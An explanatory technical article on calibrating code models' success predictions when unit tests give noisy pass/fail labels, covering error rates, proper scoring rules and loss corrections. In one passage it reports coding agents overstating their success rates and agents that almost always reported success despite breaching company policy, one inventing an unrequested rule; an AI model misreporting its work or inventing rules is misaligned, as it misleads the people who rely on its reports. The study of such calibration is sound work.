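# Learning calibrated success predictions from noisy test results

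## Test results as imperfect labels for working code

A success prediction is the probability a language model gives that a program it has written works. Developers want this number because code that very probably works can go in after a quick look, while code with even odds needs a careful review. The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes are a poor substitute. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of single-line code completions, and only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed. Asking models to state their chance of success has not worked well either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that three coding agents all overestimated their success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

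An obvious remedy is to have the model write programs and state the probability that each one works, then train those probabilities towards the test results. These results are noisy labels, meaning they are sometimes wrong, because test suites pass some incorrect programs and fail some correct ones.

### One program and its test result

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The model submits a function that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element, along with a success prediction of q = 0.80. A test suite that the model never sees then runs the function on six lists and compares its outputs with the expected ones.

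The function is wrong because it returns 7 on the list 3, 7, 7, where the right answer is 3. It still passes every test if none of the six lists repeats its largest number. A test suite can just as easily reject a function that meets all the task's requirements. For example, another function gives the right answer wherever one exists and raises an error on a list holding only the number 5, a case for which the task does not specify a result. If one test expects an empty value there, this function fails the suite.

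Whether a program is correct and whether it passes its tests are separate outcomes. Let Y = 1 if the program does what the task requires and 0 otherwise. Let T = 1 if it passes the whole test suite and 0 otherwise. Whoever trains the model observes T and usually never learns Y.

Probabilities for Y and T express the predictor's uncertainty, since the sorting function already has its bug and a second run of the same tests will normally give the same result. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) gives the medical example of a patient with abdominal pain and fever who has a single true diagnosis, although the clinician is unsure whether it is appendicitis or a kidney stone. In the same way, q summarises what the available information supports. Let p be the probability that Y = 1 given what the predictor can observe, and t the probability that T = 1 given the same information.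 A predictor that sees only the task statement might reasonably put p at 0.6. One that reads the code and detects the repeated-maximum bug should put p at zero, but might still put t at 0.7 because most test suites for this task probably leave that case out.

Some of the randomness comes from the tests. Programmers call a test flaky if the same code sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, and Spiess and colleagues list flakiness among the weaknesses of test-based labels. Most suites are repeatable, though. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), which trains probes to predict an agent's success from its internal activations, relies on coding benchmarks because unit tests offer "objective, deterministic ground-truth verification". That is a fair description of T, but a deterministic test can still give the same wrong result on every run.

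### The two-by-two table

Two rates describe how often a test suite gives the wrong result. The false-pass rate, a, is the probability that an incorrect program passes, and the false-fail rate, b, is the probability that a correct program fails. The table applies a = 0.20 and b = 0.05 to 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct. These rates are invented for illustration, and measured rates vary from suite to suite.

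| | Passes (T = 1) | Fails (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (Y = 1), 600 programs | 1 − b = 0.95, or 570 programs | b = 0.05, or 30 programs |
| Incorrect (Y = 0), 400 programs | a = 0.20, or 80 programs | 1 − a = 0.80, or 320 programs |

The four probabilities form the noise-transition matrix, which gives the chance of each observed label for each true state. Each row of the matrix sums to one.

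The false-pass rate a is different from the share of passing programs that are incorrect. Here 650 programs pass and 80 of them are incorrect, which is about 12%, while the false-pass rate is 20%. The share also depends on how many of the tested programs are correct. If the same suite tests 1,000 programs of which only 100 are correct, 95 correct programs and 180 incorrect ones pass. About 65% of the passing programs are then incorrect, although a is still 20%.

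Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b, measures how well the suite separates the two groups. It equals the pass rate of correct programs minus the pass rate of incorrect ones, in this example 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use it in *Rate or Fate?* to describe unit tests that serve as training rewards. At J = 1 the tests make no errors. At J = 0 correct and incorrect programs pass equally often, so a result carries no information about correctness. Below zero, a pass is evidence that the program is wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that J is also the determinant of the transition matrix. A non-zero determinant makes it possible to work backwards from test results to correctness.

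J does not show which type of error is more common. Swapping the two rates, so that a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, leaves J at 0.75, but 500 of the same 1,000 programs now pass instead of 650. The pass rate changes from 65% to 50%, so it is now below the 60% of programs that are correct instead of above it. A suite can also be useful when J is small. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, notes that the usual condition is only that the two rates sum to less than one, so either may exceed one half. For example, a thin suite that 60% of incorrect programs pass is still informative if nearly all correct programs pass it too.

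Thin coverage raises a, and faulty tests raise b. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, describes both defects in earlier datasets. Some check each program on a handful of handwritten cases, and one contains many test inputs that break the problem's rules, so that correct solutions fail. *AetherCode* treats a whole suite as a classifier of programs and uses more than 30,000 human-written solutions to compute the pass rate of known-correct solutions (1 − b) and the rejection rate of known-incorrect ones (1 − a). These rates depend on both the suite and the solutions, so a could be different on the same tests for a language model that makes different mistakes from those programmers.

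### What "correct" means

All of this depends on how Y is defined. Spiess and colleagues mention several possible definitions of correct code, such as an exact match with a reference solution, success on tests, approval in code review, and formal verification. They reject exact match as too strict, since different code can do the same job, and choose tests because they are common and easy to automate. That choice is sensible for an experiment, but it makes a and b zero by definition, because "correct" then means "passes". A user who wants to know whether the code works gets only a prediction of whether it passes the tests.

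Both rates depend on which of the remaining meanings of "correct" is used. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 programs, "correct" first means that a program meets its specification. A reviewer who accepts only programs that meet the specification might still reject 100 that also passed the tests, perhaps because they are too slow or nobody else could maintain them. By the reviewer's standard, 500 programs are correct, and 30 of those fail the tests, so b rises to 0.06. The other 500 are incorrect, and 180 of them pass, so a rises to 0.36. With the same tests, J drops from 0.75 to 0.58.

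Code can run without errors and still fall far short of its purpose. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports on agents that wrote code to operate business-management software. Malformed requests produced error messages that the agents could act on, but breaches of company policy produced none, and the agents almost always reported success. In one case, an agent invented a rule for storing damaged LED boards in the fridge and wrote working code that followed it.

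### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events to which it gives probability q happen with frequency q, for every q it uses. For example, it rains on 70% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines calibration the same way for models of code, requiring stated confidence to equal the frequency of correct outputs at every confidence level.

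A definition of calibration must name the event being predicted. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the standard review of the subject, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the events that occur. The same forecasts can therefore be calibrated for one event but not for another. A predictor that assigns a probability of 0.65 to each of the 1,000 programs in the table is perfectly calibrated for passing, since 650 pass, but miscalibrated for correctness, since 600 are correct.

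Calibration is also different from accuracy and from ranking. Suppose six of ten programs are correct. A predictor that assigns 0.60 to every program is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. A second predictor assigns 0.99 to each correct program and 0.90 to each incorrect one. It ranks the programs perfectly but is badly calibrated, because none of the programs it rated at 0.90 work. With a cut-off of 0.5, both predictors label all ten programs correct, so both are 60% accurate. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state confidence before and after reasoning, reports separate measures for this reason. It measures ranking with AUROC, which can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

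### Scoring a prediction

Training a predictor requires a loss, which is a number that scores each forecast against its outcome. Two losses are standard, and lower is better for both. The Brier loss is the squared error, (q − T)². The log loss is −ln q if the program passes and −ln(1 − q) if it fails. For the forecast q = 0.80 in the opening example, a pass gives a Brier loss of 0.04 and a log loss of 0.22, and a failure gives 0.64 and 1.61. The Brier loss never exceeds 1, but the log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the program fails after a forecast of exactly 1.

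Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. They are in fact strictly proper, meaning that every other report does worse. For the Brier loss a line of algebra shows why. If the program passes with probability t, the expected loss is

t(1 − q)² + (1 − t)q² = (q − t)² + t(1 − t).

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first vanishes only at q = t. For the log loss, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives q = t again. With t = 0.80, the expected losses of four possible reports are:

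| Report q | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.170 | 0.526 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.170 | 0.545 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | infinite |

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property, such as the absolute difference between q and T. When t = 0.80, the expected penalty is 0.32 for an honest report of 0.80 but 0.20 for a report of 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming more certainty than it has.

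Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise and sum the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles the Brier score for a yes-or-no event. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as losses and use a single squared term. They also prove that a score is strictly proper exactly when its average over all cases is lowest for the forecaster that reports, in each case, the probability of the outcome given what it observes. This is the version of propriety that matters for training a model on many different programs. Puri and colleagues describe a use in reinforcement learning, where the model's reward is its correctness minus the Brier loss of its stated confidence.

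A proper score rewards ranking as well as calibration. Measured against true correctness, the predictor that gave 0.60 ten times has an average Brier loss of 0.24, and the one with the perfect ranking and inflated numbers has 0.32. Neither is good, but even a low loss can come from an uninformative predictor, so the usual check is the Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over always predicting the overall success rate. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applies it to confidence scores after a standard recalibration. The Brier loss fell substantially, but the skill scores stayed close to zero, with the largest at about 0.01 to 0.02. The recalibrated numbers were no longer overconfident, but they carried almost no information about which programs would pass. This is probably not a hard limit, since Spiess and colleagues reached a skill score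 of 0.15 on code completion by showing GPT-3.5 a few relevant worked examples.

### Two kinds of label error

The table used one value of a for all incorrect programs and one value of b for all correct ones. This is class-conditional noise, which means that once true correctness is known, nothing else about the case affects the chance of a wrong label. An overloaded grading machine that terminates one run in twenty at random would produce it. Correct programs would fail 5% of the time on every task, and the terminations would not change the results of incorrect programs that were going to fail anyway.

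With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also varies with the task or the program. For example, every function with the repeated-maximum bug passes the six lists without a repeated maximum, while a function that returns the smallest value fails. Both functions are incorrect, but their chances of passing are 1 and 0. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) writes the two error rates as functions of the instance and requires their sum to stay below one for every instance, so that the label is always informative. Most methods assume that the error rates are the same for every instance. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), instance-dependent noise had been studied much less because it is harder to model.

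If the program and the tests are both deterministic, each wrong label has a definite cause in the program or the tests, so strictly speaking no error is random. The class-conditional model can still hold for a particular predictor if, once correctness is known, nothing in the predictor's input helps to predict the test suite's errors. A predictor whose only input is a short task description may come close to meeting this condition, but one that can recognise the kinds of bug that tests tend to miss does not.

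Cai and colleagues make the class-conditional assumption for automated checkers in general, but concede that in real use the errors can depend on content, and so treat the two rates as effective averages. These averages can hide large differences between test suites. If half of the incorrect programs face thorough suites with a = 0.02 and the other half face thin ones with a = 0.38, with b = 0.05 throughout, the overall false-pass rate is still 0.20 and the overall J is still 0.75. But J is 0.93 on the thorough suites and 0.57 on the thin ones, so a pass on a thin suite is much weaker evidence than it would be at the average rates.

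## What a proper scoring rule teaches when labels come from tests

A model trained with the Brier or log loss on test results learns the probability that a program passes, which can be higher or lower than the probability that it is correct. The difference is easiest to work out under class-conditional noise, where the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b are the same for every program.

### From correctness to passing

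A program can pass in two ways. Either it is correct and the tests accept it, which has probability p(1 − b), or it is incorrect and the tests miss the fault, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding the two gives

t = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + Jp.

The chance of passing is therefore a straight-line function of the chance of being correct. It starts at a for a program that is certainly incorrect and rises to 1 − b for one that is certainly correct. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general formula in which every case has its own error rates, and constant rates reduce it to this line. For the suite with a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the line gives:

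| Chance of being correct, p | Chance of passing, t | Difference, t − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | +0.175 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | +0.075 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The difference equals a − (a + b)p, which is zero at the crossover point p = a/(a + b), here 0.80. A model that reports t overestimates the probability of correctness below the crossover and underestimates it above. The crossover depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Swapping the rates would leave J at 0.75 but move the crossover to 0.20, so the reports would be too low over most of the range.

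The same line can be written as a weighted average, t = Jp + (1 − J) × a/(a + b). With J = 0.75, each prediction moves a quarter of the way from p to 0.80. Test errors therefore narrow the range of predictions around the crossover, and a less informative suite narrows it more.

A model can be overconfident on average and still underconfident about its best programs. Of the 1,000 programs in the earlier table, 60% are correct and 65% pass, so reports of t average five points too high. Yet a program that is certainly correct gets only 0.95. The average error grows on harder tasks, even if the tests stay the same. If only 10% of programs are correct, 27.5% pass, and reports average 17.5 points too high.

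Some suites make only one kind of error. If b = 0, every correct program passes. A suite whose expected outputs are all right but which covers few cases comes close to this. The crossover is then at 1 and t exceeds p by a(1 − p), so the model's report is too high unless p = 1. With a = 0.20, a program with a 0.50 chance of being correct gets a report of 0.60. If a = 0, every incorrect program fails, the crossover is at 0, and t falls short of p by bp. With b = 0.05, the same program gets a report of 0.475. A failure proves a program incorrect when b = 0, and a pass proves it correct when a = 0, but the predictions are still biased because the model makes them without seeing the result.

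### Why more data does not help

Every strictly proper score, including the Brier and log losses, has its lowest expected value on test results when the model reports t, which here equals a + Jp. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same linear relationship for a family of training objectives.

True correctness affects the loss only through the test result, so nothing in training favors predicting p over t. Adding programs brings the average training loss closer to its expected value, which is lowest at t. A program that is certainly incorrect should get 0.20 whether the model trains on ten thousand programs or ten million, though the larger set gives a more precise estimate. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) makes this point about its baseline, training without any correction, where the average loss on noisy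 labels converges to a biased estimate of the loss on true labels.

Checking the model against more test results does not reveal the problem either. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies medical annotation and crowdsourcing, where several people label each case and all of them make mistakes. It reports that a larger evaluation set generally leaves the bias in place, and that averaging the labels or taking a majority vote does not necessarily remove it. Rerunning a deterministic test suite does not help at all, because it produces the same labels each time.

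All this concerns the minimum of the expected loss, which a real model may not reach. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, describe two phases of training, in which the model first approaches this minimum and then drifts away as it memorises individual labels. A model that has memorised its test results will give reports near 0 or 1 on the training programs. More data helps reduce memorisation, but the target the model approaches is still t.

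They illustrate the first phase with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. After training with 20% of the labels flipped, and stopping early to avoid memorisation, the network classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels. However, the first network's probabilities were clearly less certain. Their proofs explain this for the case where both classes have the same flip rate, which puts the crossover at 0.5 for a yes-or-no label. In that case, the probability learned from noisy labels favours the same class as the true probability but is on average less certain, and it is not calibrated to the true labels.

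### What a test-calibrated prediction means

A real model will rarely report t exactly, because it overlooks some of the information in front of it. A similar formula nevertheless holds for any predictor that is calibrated to test results. Take all the programs that receive the report q. A fraction q of them pass. If the incorrect ones among them pass at rate a and the correct ones fail at rate b, then q equals a plus J times the fraction that are correct, so

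P(correct given q) = (q − a)/J.

With the example suite, a report of 0.65 means a 60% chance of being correct, 0.95 means a 100% chance, and 0.20 means a 0% chance. Hanada and Futami state the relation between noisy and true frequencies for any fixed predictor. They explicitly assume that, once true correctness is fixed, the error rates do not vary with the prediction.

The formula also gives a check on that premise, because a test-calibrated predictor should never report a number below a or above 1 − b. If a model reports 0.99 for a large group of programs and 99% of them do pass, the formula gives them a 1.05 chance of being correct. Either the assumed rates are wrong or they vary with q.

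The formula fails badly in the extreme case where a model can predict exactly which of the 1,000 programs will pass the tests. The model reports 1 for the 650 that pass and 0 for the other 350, so it is perfectly calibrated to the tests. The formula gives 1.07 for the first group and −0.27 for the second, while the true fractions of correct programs are 88% and 9%. The premise fails because every incorrect program with a report of 1 passes and every incorrect program with a report of 0 fails. A model that recognises only a few of the bugs that tests tend to miss violates the premise less severely. Error rates that vary by program in this way need separate treatment.

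A predictor can be calibrated to both passing and correctness. Among programs with the same report q, the number that pass minus the number that are correct equals the number of false passes minus the number of false fails, because correct programs that pass are counted in both totals. A predictor calibrated to one is therefore also calibrated to the other when there are as many false passes as false fails at every q. This follows from counting alone, so it holds whatever the errors depend on.

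With constant error rates, the balance requires a(1 − p) = bp, which is true only at the crossover, so the predictor would have to report 0.80 every time. For example, if 800 of 1,000 programs are correct, and the suite wrongly fails 40 of them and wrongly passes 40 of the other 200, then 800 programs pass, and a constant report of 0.80 matches both the fraction that are correct and the fraction that pass. For the predictor to use several different reports, the error rates would have to change with q. The two rates would have to be equal at q = 0.5, and the false-pass rate would have to be nine times the false-fail rate at q = 0.9. Nothing about how people write tests makes this pattern likely.

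Test errors can balance out over the whole set of programs and still skew the predictions for each part of it. Suppose half the programs have a 60% chance of being correct and the other half are certainly correct. Overall, 80% are correct and 80% pass, so a developer who compares only these totals will find nothing wrong. But a model trained on the test results predicts 65% for the first half and 95% for the second.

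### The penalty for reporting the chance of correctness

Suppose a model has worked out p and reports it, although its training loss uses test results. Putting q = p into the expected Brier loss, (q − t)² + t(1 − t), shows that it loses an extra

(p − t)² = (a − (a + b)p)²

compared with reporting t. For the log loss, the extra amount is t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p)). The table gives both for a = 0.20 and b = 0.05.

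| p, reported instead of t | t | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 0.2075 | 0.0390 | 0.453 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.0306 | 0.121 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.0056 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.9425 | 0.0023 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | infinite |

Under the Brier loss, the penalty never exceeds the larger of a² and b². It is 0.04 for a program that is certainly incorrect and 0.0025 for one that is certainly correct. The first penalty is sixteen times the second because the false-pass rate is four times the false-fail rate, and the loss squares these rates. Training on this suite therefore discourages confident rejection much more than confident approval.

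The log loss has no such limit. If the report is 0 and the program passes, the loss is infinite. One in five incorrect programs passes, and just one passing program with a report of 0 makes the average loss over the training set infinite. A report of 1 also gives an infinite loss if the program fails, as one in twenty correct programs does. Near 0 and 1, the log penalty keeps rising after the Brier penalty has levelled off. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the extra log loss rises from 0.45 to 0.89, while the extra Brier loss rises only from 0.039 to 0.040.

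The two losses may also differ in how fast they change an extreme report during training. Suppose a network computes q by passing a raw score through the logistic function, a common way to turn any number into a probability. The expected slope with respect to the raw score is q − t for the log loss and 2(q − t)q(1 − q) for the Brier loss. If a model reports 0.01 for a program that passes with probability 0.20, these slopes are −0.19 and about −0.004, so the log loss would raise the report about fifty times as fast, other things being equal. Both losses have their minimum at 0.20, so a confident rejection might last longer under the Brier loss only because training has not finished.

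### Rankings survive, but cut-offs move

As long as J is positive, the line slopes upwards, so a program with a higher p also has a higher t. A developer can therefore pick the ten programs most likely to be correct using a model's estimates of t, without adjusting them. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other particles, notes that an optimal scoring function can be learned from class-conditionally noisy labels and that "the only difficulty lies in finding the decision threshold".

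A model's ranking can score lower against test results than against true correctness. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) gives a formula relating ranking error measured with noisy labels to ranking error measured with true labels. In the running example, 88% of passing programs and 9% of failing ones are correct. A model that ranked every correct program above every incorrect one would have an AUROC of 1 against true correctness but, by the formula, only about 0.90 against the test results.

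A fixed cut-off on p must be converted before it is applied to t. A rule that accepts programs with p above c should accept those with t above a + Jc. Suppose a developer wants to merge code without review if it has at least a 90% chance of being correct, and to discard it if the chance is below 30%. With the example suite, the right cut-offs on a model that reports t are 0.875 and 0.425. If the developer keeps 0.90 and 0.30, merging requires a 93% chance of being correct, and discarding requires a chance below 13%. The developer then reviews some programs that should have been merged and many that should have been discarded.

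Only a cut-off at the crossover is unchanged by label noise. Menon and colleagues prove this for errors that are equally common in both directions, where the crossover is one half. This explains why label noise can leave accuracy intact in experiments that flip both classes equally and predict the likelier class. There is no particular reason to expect test suites to make the two errors equally often. In the running example, a program with p = 0.45 has t = 0.5375, so a cut-off of one half on t accepts a program that is more likely wrong than right.

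Someone who knows a and b can move the cut-off, or convert each report back to a chance of being correct with (q − a)/J. This conversion can also be built into the training loss. Without the rates, test results usually do not determine where the cut-off should go. Suppose a program passes with probability 0.60. If a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, its chance of being correct is 53%, but if a = 0.35 and b = 0.05, it is 42%. If every program has at least a 0.35 chance of passing, both pairs of rates fit all the test results equally well, yet they lead to opposite decisions when the cut-off is a 50% chance of being correct. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most classification problems with noisy labels and unknown rates, the data do not identify the best decision rule. The data do identify it in some special cases, including one in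 which the two true classes are balanced.

### Softer labels and robust losses

Replacing the pass/fail labels with probabilities corrects the average prediction but squeezes the predictions into a still narrower range. In the running example, a passing program has an 88% chance of being correct and a failing one a 9% chance, so the model is trained towards 0.88 after a pass and 0.09 after a failure. The best report under the Brier loss is then the average of these targets, about 0.09 + 0.79t, where t is the program's chance of passing. The average over all 1,000 programs is 0.60, which is right. But a certainly incorrect program now gets 0.24 instead of 0.20, and a certainly correct one gets 0.84 instead of 0.95.

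Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, analyse a similar attempt for forecasts of continuous quantities, which allows for measurement error by comparing each forecast with a spread of values around the observation. They show that the altered score is no longer proper, because a forecaster does best by reporting the true distribution with extra measurement error added.

A more ambitious proposal is to use a robust loss, one whose best predictor is the same for noisy labels as for true ones. Nobody would then need to know a or b. The main family is the symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if, for any report, the loss after a pass and the loss after a failure add up to the same constant. The absolute difference between q and the label is an example, because (1 − q) + q = 1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues list the sigmoid and ramp losses as symmetric and the squared and logistic losses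 as not.

The robustness follows from a short calculation. Suppose every label, pass or fail, is wrong with probability e. The expected loss on a noisy label is (1 − e) times the loss on the true label plus e times the loss on the opposite label. If the two losses sum to a constant K, this equals (1 − 2e) times the loss on the true label, plus eK. For e below one half, the noise shrinks the loss and adds a constant, and neither change affects which predictor is best.

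A robust loss protects the choice between correct and incorrect, but not the probability. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no robust loss is strictly proper. A strictly proper loss has a single best predictor, which is p with true labels and t with noisy ones. A robust loss must keep the same best predictor in both cases, so a strictly proper loss cannot be robust when p and t differ.

Predictions can be calibrated without recovering p, but Olmin and Lindsten show that symmetric losses do not guarantee even this weaker property. For a yes-or-no label, the best predictor under a symmetric loss needs only two values, one for cases with a probability of at least one half and another for the rest. For the absolute difference, these values are 1 and 0, as Brehmer and Gneiting also find. If half of a set of programs have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.9, a model trained with this loss on true labels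 reports 1 for all of them, although only 75% are correct. A model trained with the Brier loss on the example suite's results would report 0.65 and 0.875, which are much closer to the true probabilities.

Another symmetric loss might have 0.75 as its upper value, and it would be calibrated for these programs, but the proof rules this out as a general solution. If every true probability moves slightly towards one half, each case stays on the same side of one half, so the loss still produces the same two reports. But the actual frequencies have changed, so the reports no longer match them.

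The absolute difference protects accuracy only when errors are equally common in both directions, as they are in Olmin and Lindsten's noise model. Its best report switches from 0 to 1 at t = 0.5, which corresponds to p = 0.40 when a = 0.20 and b = 0.05. The model therefore reports 1 for programs whose chance of being correct is between 40% and 50%, although they are more likely to be incorrect. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) treats unequal error rates as a special case of non-uniform noise, for which its general results require a best possible loss of zero on true labels. That requires the input to determine whether the program is correct, which leaves no uncertainty to predict. The paper's alternative for class-conditional noise is a new loss constructed from the error rates, so those rates must again be known.

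Symmetric losses are easier to justify when the aim is ranking. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that, under a broad noise model that includes class-conditional errors, the ranking that minimizes a symmetric loss over pairs of cases is the same for noisy labels as for true ones. The error rates can be unequal and unknown. Unlike the argument from the upward-sloping line, this result does not require a model flexible enough to represent t. They also report experiments in which symmetric losses did significantly better than other losses. But a success prediction needs a probability of correctness, and converting a ranking into probabilities makes the error rates matter again.

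Robust losses also do not prevent memorisation. Olmin and Lindsten trained networks on images of handwritten digits with label noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. With the log loss, accuracy on the noisy training labels approached 100% within 500 passes through the data, while accuracy on clean test images fell. With the absolute difference, test accuracy stayed high because training got stuck before it reached the minimum. When they repeated the training with the absolute difference, starting from the weights of networks that had already memorised the labels, the networks followed much the same pattern as under the log loss and reached a lower training loss than those started from random weights.

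### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) measured how wrong labels affect a classifier's stated confidence. The classifier, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with several possible answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each answer a probability. A large language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. In some runs, Khan and Misri replaced a share of these labels with wrong ones. They scored every run on 1,065 other examples whose labels they left unchanged.

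In the random runs, a wrong label could be any answer other than the original. In the confusable run, each answer had a fixed replacement, the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. The table also includes the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
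|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

The model went from overconfident to underconfident in every run with wrong labels. With 10% of labels replaced, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error fell slightly, so the reversal is not visible in either number. The confusable run looks better calibrated than the random run with the same share of wrong labels because its accuracy dropped further, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence. Mean confidence was almost the same, at about 72% in the confusable run and 71% in the random run.

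The size of the effect is roughly what the theory predicts. Olmin and Lindsten extend the straight line to questions with K possible answers, where random replacement at rate e turns a probability g into (1 − eK/(K − 1))g + e/(K − 1). The clean models had a mean confidence of 93.5%. For questions with three to twelve answers, the formula lowers this to about 84%, 75% and 57% at the three noise levels, and the measured values were 82%, 71% and 54%. The comparison is rough because it starts from the clean models' confidence, which was too high.

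The experiment cannot show that the training loss alone was responsible. After training, Laya's trainer rescales the probabilities using a temperature fitted on a held-out part of the training data. In the noisy runs, that part contained the same share of wrong labels, so the rescaling would have lowered confidence even if the model had learned the right probabilities. Khan and Misri acknowledge that no run separates the two causes. Each noisy condition was also run only once, although the four clean runs agreed so closely that chance is unlikely to explain a 31-point swing. All the data were synthetic, and a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the supposedly clean labels.

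The direction of the change also depends on what the model was predicting. Laya's confidence is the probability of its most likely answer, which is never below an even split between the answers. Random replacement pulls every probability towards an even split, so it could only lower that confidence. A success prediction can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and with a = 0.20 and b = 0.05 the pull is towards 0.80. A coding model that solves few of its tasks would therefore become overconfident from the same kind of training.

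## Correcting the score for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can change the training loss so that the model minimizes it by reporting the chance of being correct instead of the chance of passing. One method, backward correction, adjusts the loss for each test result so that on average it equals the loss on the true label. The other, forward correction, keeps the ordinary loss but converts the model's report into a probability of passing before scoring it. Both methods assume class-conditional noise and known error rates, although the rates are hard to find.

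### Inverting the transition matrix

Let L(q, 1) be the loss for reporting q on a correct program and L(q, 0) the loss for the same report on an incorrect one. The developer wants to charge these losses but cannot tell which applies. The developer can only choose one loss to charge after a pass, C(q, 1), and another to charge after a failure, C(q, 0). For correct programs the average charge is right if

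(1 − b) C(q, 1) + b C(q, 0) = L(q, 1),

and for incorrect programs it is right if

a C(q, 1) + (1 − a) C(q, 0) = L(q, 0).

The coefficients on the left form the rows of the noise-transition matrix, M. Its determinant is J, so M has an inverse whenever J is not zero.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1 − b, b | a, 1 − a |
| Inverse of M | (1 − a)/J, −b/J | −a/J, (1 − b)/J |
| M in the running example | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.80 |
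| Inverse in the running example | 1.067, −0.067 | −0.267, 1.267 |

The first row of the inverse gives the corrected loss after a pass, and the second row gives it after a failure. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the corrected loss after a pass is 1.067 times the loss for a correct program minus 0.067 times the loss for an incorrect one. After a failure, it is 1.267 times the loss for an incorrect program minus 0.267 times the loss for a correct one. The subtracted terms cancel the losses that are misassigned because of test errors.

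*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) gave this construction for two classes and any bounded loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of classes and named it backward correction, because it goes one step back through the noise process.

Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) give a more general version in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*. They call a noise process reconstructible if some linear map undoes it, and note that the map can have negative entries, so it need not be a noise process itself. Their definition also covers labels that are sometimes missing. If a grading machine occasionally returns no result, the developer has three corrected scores to choose but only two equations to satisfy, which means many corrections give the right averages.

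### The corrected label

Applying the inverse to the label itself, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, gives the corrected label

U = (T − a)/J.

The mean of U given Y is Y. Correct programs pass at rate 1 − b, so their mean U is (1 − b − a)/J = 1. Incorrect programs pass at rate a, so their mean U is (a − a)/J = 0. For a program with probability p of being correct, the mean of U is therefore p.

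In the running example, U is 0.80/0.75 = 1.067 after a pass and −0.20/0.75 = −0.267 after a failure. Among the 600 correct programs, 570 passes add 608 and 30 failures subtract 8, for a total of 600. Among the 400 incorrect programs, 80 passes add 85.3 and 320 failures subtract the same amount, for a total of zero.

These values only make sense as averages, since no program has a 106.7% chance of being correct. Clipping U to the range from 0 to 1 would remove the correction entirely, because it turns 1.067 into 1 and −0.267 into 0, which are the original test results.

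With U, the backward correction of any loss takes one line:

C(q, T) = U × L(q, 1) + (1 − U) × L(q, 0).

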